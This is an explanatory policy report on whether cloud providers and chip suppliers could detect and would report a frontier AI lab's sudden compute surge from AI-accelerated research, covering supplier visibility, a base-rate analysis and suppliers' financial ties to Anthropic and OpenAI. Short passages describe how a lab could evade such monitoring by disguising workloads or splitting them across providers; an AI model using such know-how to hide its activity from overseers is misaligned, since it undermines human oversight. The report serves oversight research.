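# Whether cloud providers and chip suppliers would report or conceal a client's unusual AI demand

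## Frontier AI labs and the companies that supply their computing power

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Training, running and experimenting with models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Labs get most of it from compute suppliers, which include both the companies that sell AI chips and the cloud providers that rent them out. The largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer ones that rent out mainly AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

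A lab that wants much more compute has to ask a supplier for it, so the supplier learns of the plan before the public does, and usually before any government. Some AI policy researchers therefore see suppliers as a possible source of early warning. It is unclear whether suppliers would pass on such a warning, since many of them also own shares in the labs, lend to them and compete with them.

### The supply chain

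The chain begins with a chip designer, the best known being Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its chips, and the Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, counts Nvidia's heavy reliance on TSMC among the main risks to the company's value. Server makers then build the chips into machines. These machines have grown large. Nvidia describes a design that joins 72 of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) to 36 general-purpose processors in one liquid-cooled system.

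Nvidia's direct customers are often these middlemen. *Segment Information*, part of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2026, lists board makers, distributors and equipment manufacturers among the company's direct customers. Nvidia also estimates there that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from customers in the United States and Europe. So the customer a chip designer invoices may be neither the company that will run the chips nor the lab that will use them.

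The finished servers go into a data centre, whose owner provides the land, building, power and cooling. A cloud provider runs the servers and sells access to them over a network. Often one company does both, but a cloud provider can also put its servers in somebody else's building. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this part of the chain has so few companies because training a large model required chips in one place, and large facilities are cheaper to run per chip than small ones.

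Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026.

Companies often fill more than one role in the AI supply chain. Google designs its own AI chips, owns data centres, rents capacity to Anthropic and runs a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. Amazon designs the Trainium chip, whose largest outside user by far is Anthropic. SpaceX now owns xAI, the lab behind the Grok models, and rents Anthropic an entire data centre that xAI had been using.

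The labs are big customers, but they are only part of the market. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. The five labs with the most compute together probably had less than half of the total. These figures are rough, particularly for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between their labs and the rest of the business.

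### What labs use compute for

AI labs spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with under 10% going to those final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final runs took about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese labs. These figures cover only three companies and measure spending rather than calculations performed, but the gap is wide enough that anyone who watches only for giant training runs will miss most of a lab's research computing.

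Serving customers is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the company's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

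Research and inference have become harder to tell apart because labs now also run their models for their own staff, to write code, launch experiments and check results. In computing terms this is inference, much like serving a customer, even though it is done for research.

### How labs obtain it

Frontier AI labs usually rent computing power from cloud providers, mostly under contracts that last years. Some large contracts can be ended at short notice. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion over the full term, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Forlini reports that by October, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

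A lab can also lease the chips themselves, as Anthropic began doing around the end of September 2026 in a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the sites, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the equipment for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. The chip company Broadcom helps finance this through loan notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Anthropic says it started the programme to depend less on its competitors. It warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use what they learn against it. Labs already treat a supplier's knowledge as valuable for commercial reasons unrelated to governments.

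Labs can also build their own data centres, as xAI did with its two Colossus sites in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use data centres that their parent companies own. In these cases the client and the cloud provider belong to the same group, so the company would be reporting on itself to the government. Only firms further up the supply chain, such as chip manufacturers and server makers, would still be outsiders.

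### Why a government might want suppliers to report

The argument rests on a hypothesis set out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. As AI systems get better at AI research, a lab gains the equivalent of a larger and faster research staff. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. If each round takes less time than the last, years of progress could happen in months or less. The paper calls this an intelligence explosion.

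Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so the loop could just as well slow down. Economists measure this balance with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds its pace if *r* equals 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the estimates rest on thin data.

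Automated researchers need compute both to run and to carry out the experiments they propose. A lab whose AI had begun to speed up its own research might therefore want far more compute for internal work than its customers' needs would explain. This is conjecture. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains were still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's measurements, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making this loop of AI self-improvement its core business plan.

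A government that heard of such a surge late could lose its chance to respond. Passing a law or negotiating with another state takes months at best, and Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare beforehand because it may be too late to act once the process starts. Governments also see little of what happens inside a lab. When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and complain about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company produces no such tests or complaints.

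Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that labs track how they divide their compute among different uses, and they consider this figure promising for confidential reports to governments. But a lab that reports on itself decides what to count, and Heim and colleagues warn that such reports may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure the results grow. A supplier keeps its own records, if only for billing, and the lab does not write them. Epoch AI assumes that chips start work between six weeks and six months after Nvidia books the sale, so a supplier could also know of an expansion before the lab had switched it on.

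Faster research may not produce the extra demand that all of this assumes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, argues that a lab could reach an intelligence explosion almost entirely through better software, without the "telltale signs of massive hardware buildout" that a supplier would notice. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the compute that a single frontier lab already has could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A lab in that position could move chips from customers to research. A better model also doesn't always need a bigger training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though data centre construction continued regardless.

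The weight of this objection depends on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion, and a lab would have to go to its suppliers for more chips. If small experiments predict well enough what works at full scale, the lab would not need them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data. Even a lab that did not need more chips might want them, because better algorithms make each chip more productive and so give a lab with money to spend a reason to buy more, though perhaps only after the acceleration has begun. A supplier's report could therefore reveal a build-up that needed hardware, but the lack of a report would be weak evidence that no acceleration was under way.

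### Four ways a supplier can respond

Unusual demand is an order or pattern of use that differs sharply from the client's past or announced needs. A supplier that notices it has four options.

*Reporting* means telling a government about the demand. Suppliers already report clients in other matters. For example, Heim and colleagues cite laws that require cloud providers to report child sexual abuse material found on their systems. Those laws concern what a client stores, not how much compute it buys.

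*Silence* means knowing of the demand and telling no one outside the contract. A mild version occurs in ordinary business. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US securities regulator that year. In two of eighteen business relationships, neither side named the other. Nothing suggests that these two involved unusual demand, and public filings cannot show what a company may have told an agency privately.

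*Concealment* goes further than silence, because the supplier takes steps that make the demand harder for others to discover. Hypothetically, a technology company that supplies its own lab could label the compute an "internal provision", so that on paper it had no customer to report. Heim and colleagues want this loophole closed. The company would only be silent if it kept its records accurate and said nothing.

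*Disclosure* means telling the public or investors. SpaceX disclosed its agreement with Anthropic in its S-1 in May 2026. The filing gave the monthly fee, the end date and the names of two data centres, but did not indicate what Anthropic meant to run there. Officials could read it at the same time as everyone else.

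## What counts as unusual demand and which suppliers can see it

To judge whether demand is unusual, a supplier has to compare it with a baseline, such as the client's past orders, its announced plans or similar companies' orders. Frontier labs are hard to judge this way because they normally grow so fast. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A rule that flagged any client whose spending tripled within a year would have flagged Anthropic that summer, regardless of how it was using the chips.

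### Size, speed, timing and purpose

To judge whether an order is unusual, a supplier needs to compare it with the client's past orders and plans. Fifty thousand chips would be an enormous order from a start-up but a modest one from OpenAI. An order for capacity that a lab announced two years ago would not be surprising.

The speed of an increase in demand matters separately from its size. New customers are a less likely explanation when a lab triples its capacity in eight weeks than when it does so in a year.

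Timing covers when the client wants the capacity and what it will pay to have it sooner. Long commitments are cheaper, so a lab that pays for speed has either misjudged its needs or found new ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's amended S-1, which puts its third-quarter spending on short-term compute at $5.0 billion. Anthropic says this compute costs significantly more than what it buys under multi-year deals. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its Anthropic Direct sites open. A supplier can therefore infer urgency from the price, though a lab that only underestimated its sales will pay the same premium.

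Purpose is what the client uses the compute for. A government worried about AI speeding up AI research would care about this most, but suppliers know the least about it.

Demand is unusual here when it is large and sudden by the client's own standards and use by the client's customers doesn't explain it. Ordinary fast growth usually shows signs outside the supplier's books, such as rising revenue, new customers and complaints about rationed service.

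### What each supplier can see

A chip designer or server maker knows what a buyer has ordered, when it is due, and whether the buyer has asked to move up the queue. It also knows how much networking equipment the buyer wants, which suggests whether the chips will work together on large jobs. If it sells through a middleman, it may not know which lab the order is for.

Chip suppliers can see less of a client's activity after delivery. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told the US Department of Commerce that once chips were sold, there was no way to monitor what their owners used them for. Modern chips produce telemetry (constant readings of their own temperature, power, load and faults), but it goes to whoever operates the servers. The chip's designer gets it only if the operator passes it on, for instance with a fault report,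 and it would show that the chip was busy but not what it was being used for.

The owner of a data centre can measure the power that the building draws, the cooling it needs and often the traffic on its outside lines. Heim and colleagues note that EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. An owner could therefore notice that a half-empty hall had filled up, but if a cloud provider rents the hall, the owner may not know which lab is using it.

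Cloud providers can see the most about a client's demand. Their account records include the capacity the client reserved, the hours it used and the payments it made. They can usually also measure utilisation (the share of time the chips are working) and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already collect much of this data for billing, marketing and improving their service.

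Providers can also learn things from support requests that usage meters don't record. A lab's engineers might ask for 50,000 chips in one connected block, or for help with a job that keeps failing after three days. Account managers may learn more when they negotiate next year's capacity. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could also ask a client to justify its activity, as banks do with suspicious transactions, but the provider would then be relying on the lab's own explanation.

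### Telling training from serving customers

Content is what the client stores or processes, including its code, training data and model weights. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large training runs from large-scale inference without looking at any of it. They could also estimate the amount of computing by multiplying four numbers:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

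If 100,000 H100s, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second, run for 30 days at 40% of their peak, they perform about 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used that total as its initial threshold for large training runs.

Training a model and serving it to customers look different from outside because they use the hardware differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one job for weeks and exchange results after every step. Traffic inside the cluster is heavy, little data goes in or out, and the chips' power draw tends to rise and fall together. A model that serves customers runs as many separate copies, which receive requests from outside and send back answers, and the load follows the customers' working day.

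Internal research can be hard to tell apart from customer use, because AI agents that write code for a lab's own researchers use chips much as customers do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, alternates between generating answers and updating the model, so it resembles both serving customers and training. The destination of the traffic is a weak clue. An internal agent's output mostly stays inside the lab's own account, but the lab may also serve a business customer on the same cloud without sending anything over the public internet.

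Suppliers can learn even less from billing about what a client uses its chips for. A lab that reserves 100,000 chips for a fixed monthly fee pays the same whether it uses them to serve customers or run experiments, so it can move all of them to research overnight without changing the invoice.

Heim and colleagues also note that without access to code and data, a provider can't verify what kind of data a model is learning from or whether the lab ran a particular safety test. They list evasion as an unsolved problem, since a client that knew which patterns the provider looked for could try to disguise its work.

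### Encryption and dedicated clusters

Cloud providers have deliberately made it hard for themselves to read their clients' content. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption, and that clients of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the keys themselves so that the provider can't read the stored data.

Data normally has to be decrypted while a chip works on it. Confidential computing protects it by doing the work in an isolated part of the hardware that even the cloud operator can't see into. Amazon's staff can maintain such a system only through a limited set of commands, none of which give access to customer data.

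These protections leave most usage records intact, so the provider still knows how many chips the client used, for how long and at what price. Lu treats figures such as processing power and training duration as objective metrics, distinct from encrypted content, though whether a provider may legally share them is a separate question. Encryption therefore hides much of the work's purpose but not its size, speed or timing. Heim and colleagues also suggest that, with more research, confidential computing might let a lab prove a claim about its work without showing its code, though the lab would have to cooperate.

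Providers can have less detailed usage records for dedicated clusters. A lab that rents a whole building can install its own software to assign jobs to machines, and the provider may then know little beyond power use, faults, and network traffic entering and leaving the building. Anthropic's leasing programme, Anthropic Direct, could work in much the same way.

Anthropic also has software that assigns work across different chips at different clouds to cut costs and reduce dependence on any one supplier. Forlini says it took years of investment to build. A cloud provider may therefore see Anthropic's load drop sharply because the work has moved to a competitor. Heim and Egan call it "structuring" when clients deliberately split work among providers to avoid a reporting rule. A provider with only its own records would find it hard to distinguish structuring from shifts like Anthropic's.

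### A lab that triples its capacity in eight weeks

A hypothetical lab has 300,000 reserved chips, half serving customers and half doing research. Its AI systems have started making its researchers much more productive. Over eight weeks, it raises its reserved capacity to 900,000 chips across four suppliers and pays extra for early delivery. It assigns all 600,000 new chips to research, along with 50,000 that had been serving customers, so research now has 800,000 chips, more than five times as many as before.

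| Supplier | Reserved chips, before and after | What else the supplier notices | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hyperscaler | 150,000 to 270,000 | Less traffic to outside users | The lab moved customers to another cloud |
| Second hyperscaler | 100,000 to 200,000 | Requests for large connected blocks of chips | The lab is training its next product |
| Neocloud | 50,000 to 130,000 | A fee for early delivery | Chips are scarce |
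| Chip supplier leasing directly to the lab | 0 to 300,000 | A large first order and a fee for early delivery | The lab wants to depend less on clouds |

The two hyperscalers each see their business with the lab roughly double, and the chip supplier has no past orders from the lab to compare, so no supplier sees a tripling. Each has a reasonable explanation for what it sees, and most suppliers would probably accept that explanation in a fast-growing market.

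Combining the four sets of records reveals a threefold increase in capacity over eight weeks and early-delivery fees at two suppliers. It can also show whether the missing traffic to outside users simply moved from one cloud to another. In the example, that traffic falls overall while capacity triples, which is hard to explain as customer growth. The combined records still couldn't establish whether AI was doing the research or the lab was preparing an unusually large product launch.

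Pooling chip orders with cloud reservations can count the same chips twice, because clouds buy the chips they rent out. Suppliers also compete with each other and may be unwilling, or not allowed, to share their client lists. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that could tell a cloud provider when a client near a reporting threshold is also using large amounts of compute elsewhere, without exposing the rest of the list. They also recommend collecting totals for each region every six months, but the example could begin and end between two collections.

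### Anthropic in early 2026

The hypothetical lab's demand is easy to explain because the example states the cause. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 shows how hard it is to judge why demand has risen when nobody outside the company knows the cause.

InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Anthropic's revenue run-rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNBC that the business had grown 80-fold. InterCapital's figures show the run-rate a little more than tripling, though it presents the 80-fold growth as happening within the first quarter. The 80-fold figure makes sense as an annual rate, since a business that triples every quarter is 81 times as large after a year. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, or about 1.8 times a quarter.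 The company attributed the surge to customer demand.

Its compute spending followed, almost tripling in two quarters, although higher prices for short-term compute account for part of the increase. Forlini's figure for the second quarter is $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Sacra, an investment research site, puts the third quarter at $9.9 billion. The size, speed and timing of the increase would have made it unusual demand under almost any definition.

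The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation is its rising revenue per dollar of compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that this ratio rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It would normally fall if a lab were taking chips away from paying customers.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that the compute figures include training new models, so research could have grown quickly while revenue grew faster. In the third quarter, compute spending rose 76% and revenue 47%, and the ratio of revenue to compute spending fell to 1.72 by Sacra's figures. Either expensive short-term compute or a shift towards research could explain much of the drop. A supplier assessing Anthropic's orders in March would not have had these public figures, because the company first published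 its S-1 in October.

The split between research and serving customers seems like it could settle whether a client's demand is unusual. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. By those figures, it spent about four times as much on research as on serving customers.

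But these two figures add up to $12.1 billion, while EconoTimes puts total compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months at $8.945 billion. Sacra's later figures imply the same total. The $9.7 billion alone exceeds that total, so it must include other expenses. It is most likely Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries and share-based pay.

The $2.4 billion is the cost of revenue, which can include costs other than compute. If all of it was compute, about $6.5 billion of the compute bill remained for other uses, or nearly three dollars for every dollar spent on serving customers. If only part of it was compute, the remainder was larger. The remainder may include free users and the staff's everyday use of Claude, so it does not measure research spending alone.

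Even so, it is probably normal for a lab to use more compute for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 also show Anthropic using more compute for research and training than for inference. A supplier or government would have to look for a sharp change in the split, using figures compiled the same way each time.

### How often a warning would be right

Real acceleration may be rare compared with ordinary surges in demand, so even a flag from a good method may be weak evidence of it. Suppose an agency reviews each frontier lab's demand every quarter, and in 1% of reviews, AI really is accelerating the lab's research. The agency flags 80% of those cases and 10% of the ordinary ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

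Out of 1,000 reviews, 10 involve real acceleration and 8 of those lead to a flag. The other 990 produce 99 false alarms. So 8 of the 107 flags are correct:

P(acceleration | flag) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 7.5%

A flag raises the chance of acceleration from 1% to more than 7%, but over 92% of flags are still false alarms. If the agency raises no flag, the chance falls to about 0.2%. This last figure depends on the 80% detection rate, which may be too high because a lab that moves existing chips to research might not order anything new.

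Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more real cases. Catching every real case would raise the share of flags that are correct from 7.5% to only about 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to about 29%. In practice, the false alarm rate could well be higher than 10%, since a boom in customer demand can make several labs look unusual at once. If it were 30%, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct.

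Flags from several suppliers add less evidence when they aren't independent. Two independent flags of this quality would raise the probability to about 39%, but the four suppliers in the running example each see part of the same expansion, so an innocent cause would mislead them all. Evidence of a different kind, such as a fall in traffic to customers, would be more informative than another supplier's order book.

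The 1% starting probability may also be out of date. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This warning makes 1% look low for Anthropic, although meeting that definition is not the same as an intelligence explosion. If the starting probability were 10%, the same flag would be right about 47% of the time.

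A low success rate is also easier to tolerate here than in a system that screens millions of people. Reviewing five labs quarterly means 20 reviews a year, so a 10% false alarm rate would produce about two mistaken flags. An agency could follow up on both by asking the labs what the compute was for, though a supplier that had mistakenly reported a major client might struggle to repair the relationship.

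## How suppliers are shareholders, lenders and rivals of the labs they serve

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a public offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale. They included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are among the companies most likely to notice if Anthropic's demand for compute became unusual.

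A supplier can own shares in a lab, sell it compute, lend it money or compete with it. Each of these ties affects what the supplier wants to happen to the lab, and most also affect what the supplier knows about it. Amazon has all four ties to Anthropic. Google has three, and has promised loans that would add the fourth.

### Shares

When Anthropic went public, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. The two companies had invested a total of roughly $51 billion, so their combined paper gain was about $260 billion.

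Much of this gain already appears in the suppliers' accounts. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private holdings, mostly from Anthropic. A supplier that owns part of a lab loses money if news about the lab frightens investors or leads a government to restrict it.

Amazon's interest is larger than its 14.6% stake suggests because it also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into a fixed number of shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculated from the final prospectus that notes with a face value of $6.2 billion convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Amazon received about 293 million of those shares at the listing. It cannot yet convert the rest because its agreement with Anthropic limits conversions that would take its ownership above 12%. Lichtenberg values the remaining shares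 at roughly $128 billion, and converting them all would give Amazon 23.6% ownership.

Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% cap that it chose not to waive, most likely because the cap uses a larger share count that includes shares Anthropic may issue later. On the widest count in the prospectus, about 18.1 billion shares, Amazon holds 10.7%. Google's cap is 14.99%.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic may matter more to it than its sales to the company. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $16 billion, before counting the notes, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon for compute average about $11 billion a year. Microsoft, by contrast, is mainly a seller. It bought $1 billion of shares at the listing and had pledged $5 billion in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic owes it an average of about $7 billion a year for compute.

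Ownership gives these companies little control. Amazon and Google hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic, whose *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". A single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Now that Anthropic is listed, a shareholder with no other tie to it would mostly read the same quarterly reports as everyone else. Amazon and Google know about its compute because they sell to it and finance it.

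Companies further up the supply chain also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. Nvidia bought $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million. These are small sums for such large companies, but even TSMC, the manufacturer at the start of the chain, now has some interest in Anthropic's share price.

### Long contracts and minimum payments

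Anthropic's contracts with the three hyperscalers contain minimum commitments, which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. The minimum for Microsoft was $44.9 billion in the amended S-1 of 2 November and $47.2 billion in the final prospectus.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that if Anthropic spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it must pay the difference. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

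A minimum commitment protects a seller if the lab's demand falls, but only while the lab can pay. Amazon's minimum is about 19% of the roughly $578 billion its cloud division had in contracted future business at the end of September. A seller in that position has to care about the lab's finances almost as much as a lender does.

Long contracts also help a supplier judge what is unusual, because they record years in advance how much capacity the client expects to need. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to buy further capacity on Google's own AI chips for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. If Anthropic suddenly asked for twice the chips scheduled for next spring, Google would know that the plan had changed, but not whether Anthropic was making up for a late delivery elsewhere.

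The hyperscalers can also see part of the demand from Anthropic's customers, because they resell its models. Customers who bought Claude through a cloud provider brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. A hyperscaler can therefore compare Anthropic's chip orders with sales of Claude through its own cloud, which it couldn't do from usage records alone. If the orders doubled while those sales stayed flat, customer growth would be a less convincing explanation, though still a possible one, since more than half of the revenue comes from elsewhere.

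Some sellers depend on Anthropic far more than the hyperscalers do. One customer accounted for $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 34.5% of the total. SpaceX does not name the customer, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it is Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, expects about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once it has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. That income is less secure than the hyperscalers' minimums because the 90-day notice clauses take effect when the two agreements' initial periods end, in January and March 2027.

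Neoclouds can be even more exposed, because many have to borrow before they can build. A company whose loans depend on a lab's promise to pay will suffer if lenders start to doubt the lab. Anthropic has signed commitments totaling about $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion is conditional or can be canceled. For example, Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the deal with Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a building lease.

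### Loans that depend on growth

Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more in financing, in steps of $5 billion. Anthropic can draw each $5 billion once its compute capacity under its agreements with Amazon reaches a set milestone. Amazon receives shares in return, up to a cap on its ownership, and any amount above the cap stays as an interest-free loan.

Amazon helps pay for Anthropic's growth and also tracks it. Amazon would have records of the capacity it sells to Anthropic anyway, but the investment milestones mean that the people who manage the investment also have to follow Anthropic's growth. A milestone reached a year early would be hard for them to miss. Faster growth also lets Amazon invest more and increase its stake sooner.

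Amazon's milestones would give only a partial warning. They cover capacity under Amazon's own agreements, so a surge that Anthropic bought entirely from SpaceXAI would not trigger one. Rijo found that the published contract redacts the capacity required for each milestone, so an outsider who saw Anthropic draw $5 billion couldn't tell how large the expansion behind it was.

Google's promised loans depend mainly on revenue. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more through December 2030 if its revenue over the previous twelve months meets certain targets, which it says it has exceeded in the past. Google's purchase of shares at the listing reduces the amount available by up to $10 billion. The loans also depend on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties, so Google may learn something about the capacity Anthropic gets elsewhere, which a cloud provider can't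 normally see.

Broadcom's loans to Anthropic work differently because Anthropic never receives any cash. Instead, it can cover up to $42 billion of the rent on its five-year chip lease by giving Broadcom notes, which are written promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion.

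Broadcom is therefore waiting for up to a third of its rent. It has also guaranteed $29 billion of debt owed by a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to another part of Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* series. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose future rent, the value of its notes and whatever it had to pay under the guarantee.

A lender has more reason to be cautious than a shareholder, because it needs the lab to survive long enough to repay. A shareholder might welcome a risky attempt to speed up AI research because the possible gains are enormous, but a lender receives the same 9% however well the attempt goes and could lose everything if it goes badly. Broadcom also owns shares, but only $1 billion worth, compared with as much as $42 billion in notes.

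### Competitors

Amazon and Google sell their own models, Nova and Gemini, to many of the businesses Anthropic wants as customers. Anthropic's prospectus says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that they may prioritize their own compute needs, or those of rival labs they have invested in, over Anthropic's.

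A supplier that competes with its client might welcome a government slowing the client down, and officials would have to consider that when they read its report. The supplier might also prefer to keep what it knew to itself. If it saw signs that the client's AI was speeding up research, it could tell its own researchers to try the same approach, unless its contract or internal rules kept the information from reaching them.

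Competing with a client also makes a supplier better at interpreting the client's usage. A company that only owns data centres may have little idea what pattern of power use reinforcement learning produces. Google trains frontier models and runs them for its own staff, so its engineers have a fair idea of how those workloads behave.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bad news about one lab could raise the value of their stake in the other, unless it led to rules for the whole industry. But Amazon would probably lose more from a problem at Anthropic than it gained at OpenAI, because its Anthropic shares are worth about three times the $50 billion it paid for its OpenAI stake.

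SpaceXAI has the simplest conflict of interest. It sells compute to Anthropic while running a rival lab, and there is no sign that it owns Anthropic shares. It gains from Anthropic's success mainly through the monthly fee Anthropic pays, and it could use the same chips to train Grok.

### OpenAI's suppliers

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab reorganised in October 2025. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake slightly lower, at 26%, but the foundation appoints the board. OpenAI has since sold more shares to other investors, so both percentages have probably fallen.

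OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). At the end of that year, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of revenue at the year's average rate. In the next quarter, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

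Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has also given it rights to some of OpenAI's research. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030 at the latest. These rights included, for example, models meant only for internal use or research. Governments find such models the hardest to see, and Microsoft could learn far more by using them than by counting chips.

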